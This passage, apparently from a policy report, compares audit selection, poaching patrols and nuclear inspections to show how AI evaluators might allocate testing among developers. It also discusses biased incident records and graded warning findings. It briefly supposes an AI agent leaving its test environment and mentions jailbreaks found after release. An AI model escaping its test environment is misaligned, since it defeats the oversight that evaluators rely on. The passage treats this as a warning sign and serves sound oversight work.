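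| Selection rule | Tax recovered | Bias in the estimated average | Spread of the estimates (standard deviation) | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

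Auditing only the most likely offenders recovered more than three times as much revenue as random selection and audited fewer honest taxpayers. But it gave a badly biased estimate of overall underpayment, because the statistical model was trained mostly on suspicious returns and extrapolated to the rest. Choosing one return in ten at random removed more than half of that bias. The differences in revenue between the last three rules could be due to chance.

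Adaptive Bin Sampling is the researchers' own method. It works as follows:

1. A statistical model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would recover.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. It draws a bin at random, with higher chances for bins with higher predictions, and then draws a return from that bin, with equal chances for each.
4. After the audit, it divides the result by the probability of choosing that return. A return with a one-in-100 chance of selection therefore counts as 100 returns.

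The final step, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, removes the bias caused by selecting suspicious returns more often. It works only if every return has some chance of selection and the IRS knows that chance.

A large drawback of Adaptive Bin Sampling is that its estimates are less accurate. Counting both bias and spread, they are typically off by about 25%, compared with 19% when the IRS chooses only the likeliest offenders and 10% when it adds a few random audits. Henderson and colleagues still prefer their method because government policy calls for unbiased estimates. Random errors also cancel out over several years, while a bias may persist. An evaluator that has only one year's results and isn't required to produce unbiased estimates might do better with a small random sample and a good model.

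Some audit rules deliberately favour tax returns whose outcome is hard to predict, so that the prediction model can learn from them. In the simulation, this led to more audits of people with very high incomes but no more revenue, probably because a few more audits would not make their returns easier to predict. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by running extra tests on a model whose behaviour is erratic, if those tests would not make it easier to predict.

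The simulation leaves out deterrence, because taxpayers in old records cannot respond to a new rule. Henderson and colleagues wrote the paper with IRS staff, and they say the agency is using this and related research to improve how it selects taxpayers to audit.

### Wildlife patrols and biased records

Poaching is closer to a security game, because poachers can watch where rangers go. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Shi, Wang and Fang, 2020) counts protecting wildlife from poachers among the field's successes. Milind Tambe, who also worked on the airport patrols, led the group that developed the best-known program, PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security). PAWS began as a security game in which poachers don't always make the best choice, and later versions rely more on machine learning to predict where poaching will happen.

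Lily Xu and colleagues described field tests of PAWS in Uganda and Cambodia in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2020). They rated areas of two parks by predicted risk and sent rangers to areas with different ratings, without telling them the ratings. For the same amount of patrolling, rangers found more snares and other signs of poaching in the areas with high ratings. This is good evidence that the predictions are informative, but it doesn't show that the patrols reduced poaching or that a game-based schedule does better than an experienced ranger would.

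The predictions also depend on biased records, because rangers record poaching only where they patrol. Suppose two halves of a park each contain ten snares, and rangers find eight in the north but only two in the south, where they seldom go. If they then divide their patrols in proportion to these records, they will keep spending 80% of their time in the north, and each year's records will seem to support that split.

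As in the tax method, dividing each count by the chance of finding a snare corrects the error and gives an estimate of ten snares for each half. But this method can't estimate the number of snares in the south if rangers never go there. Even where rangers do go, they can miss hidden snares, so PAWS's developers gave less weight to reports of no snares from places with little patrolling.

AI evaluators' records have the same bias. Much of what is publicly known about dangerous behaviour by AI agents comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed incidents and let outsiders investigate. A developer that gives evaluators no access will have a shorter record, even if its models are worse. An evaluator that uses recorded incidents to choose which developers to test should therefore also record how much testing each one has had.

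### A minimum for every nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to prevent accidents too rare to count. Under the system it introduced in 2000, every plant receives a baseline programme of inspections, whatever its record. Inspectors based at the plant do much of this work. The operator also reports indicators such as unplanned shutdowns.

The NRC grades problems by colour. For many inspection findings, the grade depends on how much the problem raises the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and one of more than one in 10,000 is red, with white and yellow in between. Worse grades bring extra inspections, first into the cause of the problem and then into how the whole plant is run. In the worst case, the NRC can order a shutdown. Harrington's watch list works in a similar way, but under the NRC's system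 even the best plants always get at least the baseline inspections.

There is no experimental evidence that this system prevents accidents. After a pilot at a few plants, the NRC switched all the other plants to it at once, which left no comparison group. Serious accidents are also so rare that a comparison would have shown little.

A failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows that a guaranteed minimum of inspections gives little protection if a good record leads inspectors to expect no problems. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had been developing for years, starting before the new system began. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had considered the operator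 a good performer and so had asked fewer questions.

### Applying the results to AI

AI evaluators could not easily repeat these experiments because they have too few models. Suppose that deep testing cuts the chance of a serious new jailbreak within three months of release from 60% to 30%. Researchers would need about 42 models that received the deep test and 42 that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. This would take seven years at the twelve releases a year counted earlier for OpenAI and Anthropic. If testing instead cut the chance of a catastrophic flaw from 5% to 2.5%, they would need about 900 models in each group.

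Random selection therefore loses most of its value for estimating overall risk. In the earlier screening example, about 17 of 20 models pass the quick test. If the evaluator gives one of these a deep test and finds a flaw, the correction used for tax audits would count it as 17 flawed models. If the deep test finds nothing, the estimate is zero. The true number is usually zero or one. Evaluators in several countries could pool many years of such results, but by then the models and the tests would have changed.

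The small number of developers does, however, make it easier to cover them all. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, so they cannot promise to visit every one. The NRC can, because it oversees only about a hundred reactors. An AI institute could likewise give every major developer a minimum amount of testing, if the developers agreed. This minimum is the easiest part of the nuclear system to adopt, and in the three-model example, setting it at 3 weeks per model made the result only slightly worse.

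Escalation has to be faster and apply to the developer instead of the model. In one Gujarat case, more than nine months passed between the first inspection and the regulator's final approval, and the regulator twice ordered the plant to close in that time. An AI model could be obsolete by then. A reactor stays much the same for decades, but an AI company replaces its models while its way of training and testing them persists. A serious flaw in one release should therefore mean more testing of the next.

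Evaluators should increase scrutiny quickly after finding a flaw but reduce it slowly after clean results, which are much weaker evidence about how careful a developer is. Suppose an evaluator thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, with a 2% chance of a flaw in each model, or careless, with a 20% chance. Finding a flaw in four weeks of testing raises the probability that the developer is careless from 50% to 91%, while finding none lowers it only to 47%. The evaluator would need 18 clean tests in a row to bring it below 10%. At six releases a year, that would take three years, and the developer may have changed in that time.

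Catastrophes are too rare to guide the allocation, so evaluators need something like the NRC's graded findings. An agent that leaves its test environment without causing harm could count as a serious warning, as a failed safety pump would at a reactor. The grades would be hard to set. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a broken pump raises the risk of core damage because they know how the plant's systems depend on each other and have long records of how often parts fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system's small failures lead to a disaster, so for now the grades would rest on expert judgement.

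The Gujarat result is the most relevant to governments that are increasing their evaluation budgets. More testing will deter few developers if nothing happens to those that do badly, and voluntary systems carry even weaker penalties than Gujarat's. But extra testing can still reduce harm because AI developers, unlike factory managers who know their pollution equipment is off, may not know about a flaw until an evaluator finds it. Those willing to fix the flaw can then do so, much as OSHA's inspectors helped employers by pointing out hazards. Penalties would do more than extra testing to deter developers that already know about their flaws and prefer to ship anyway.
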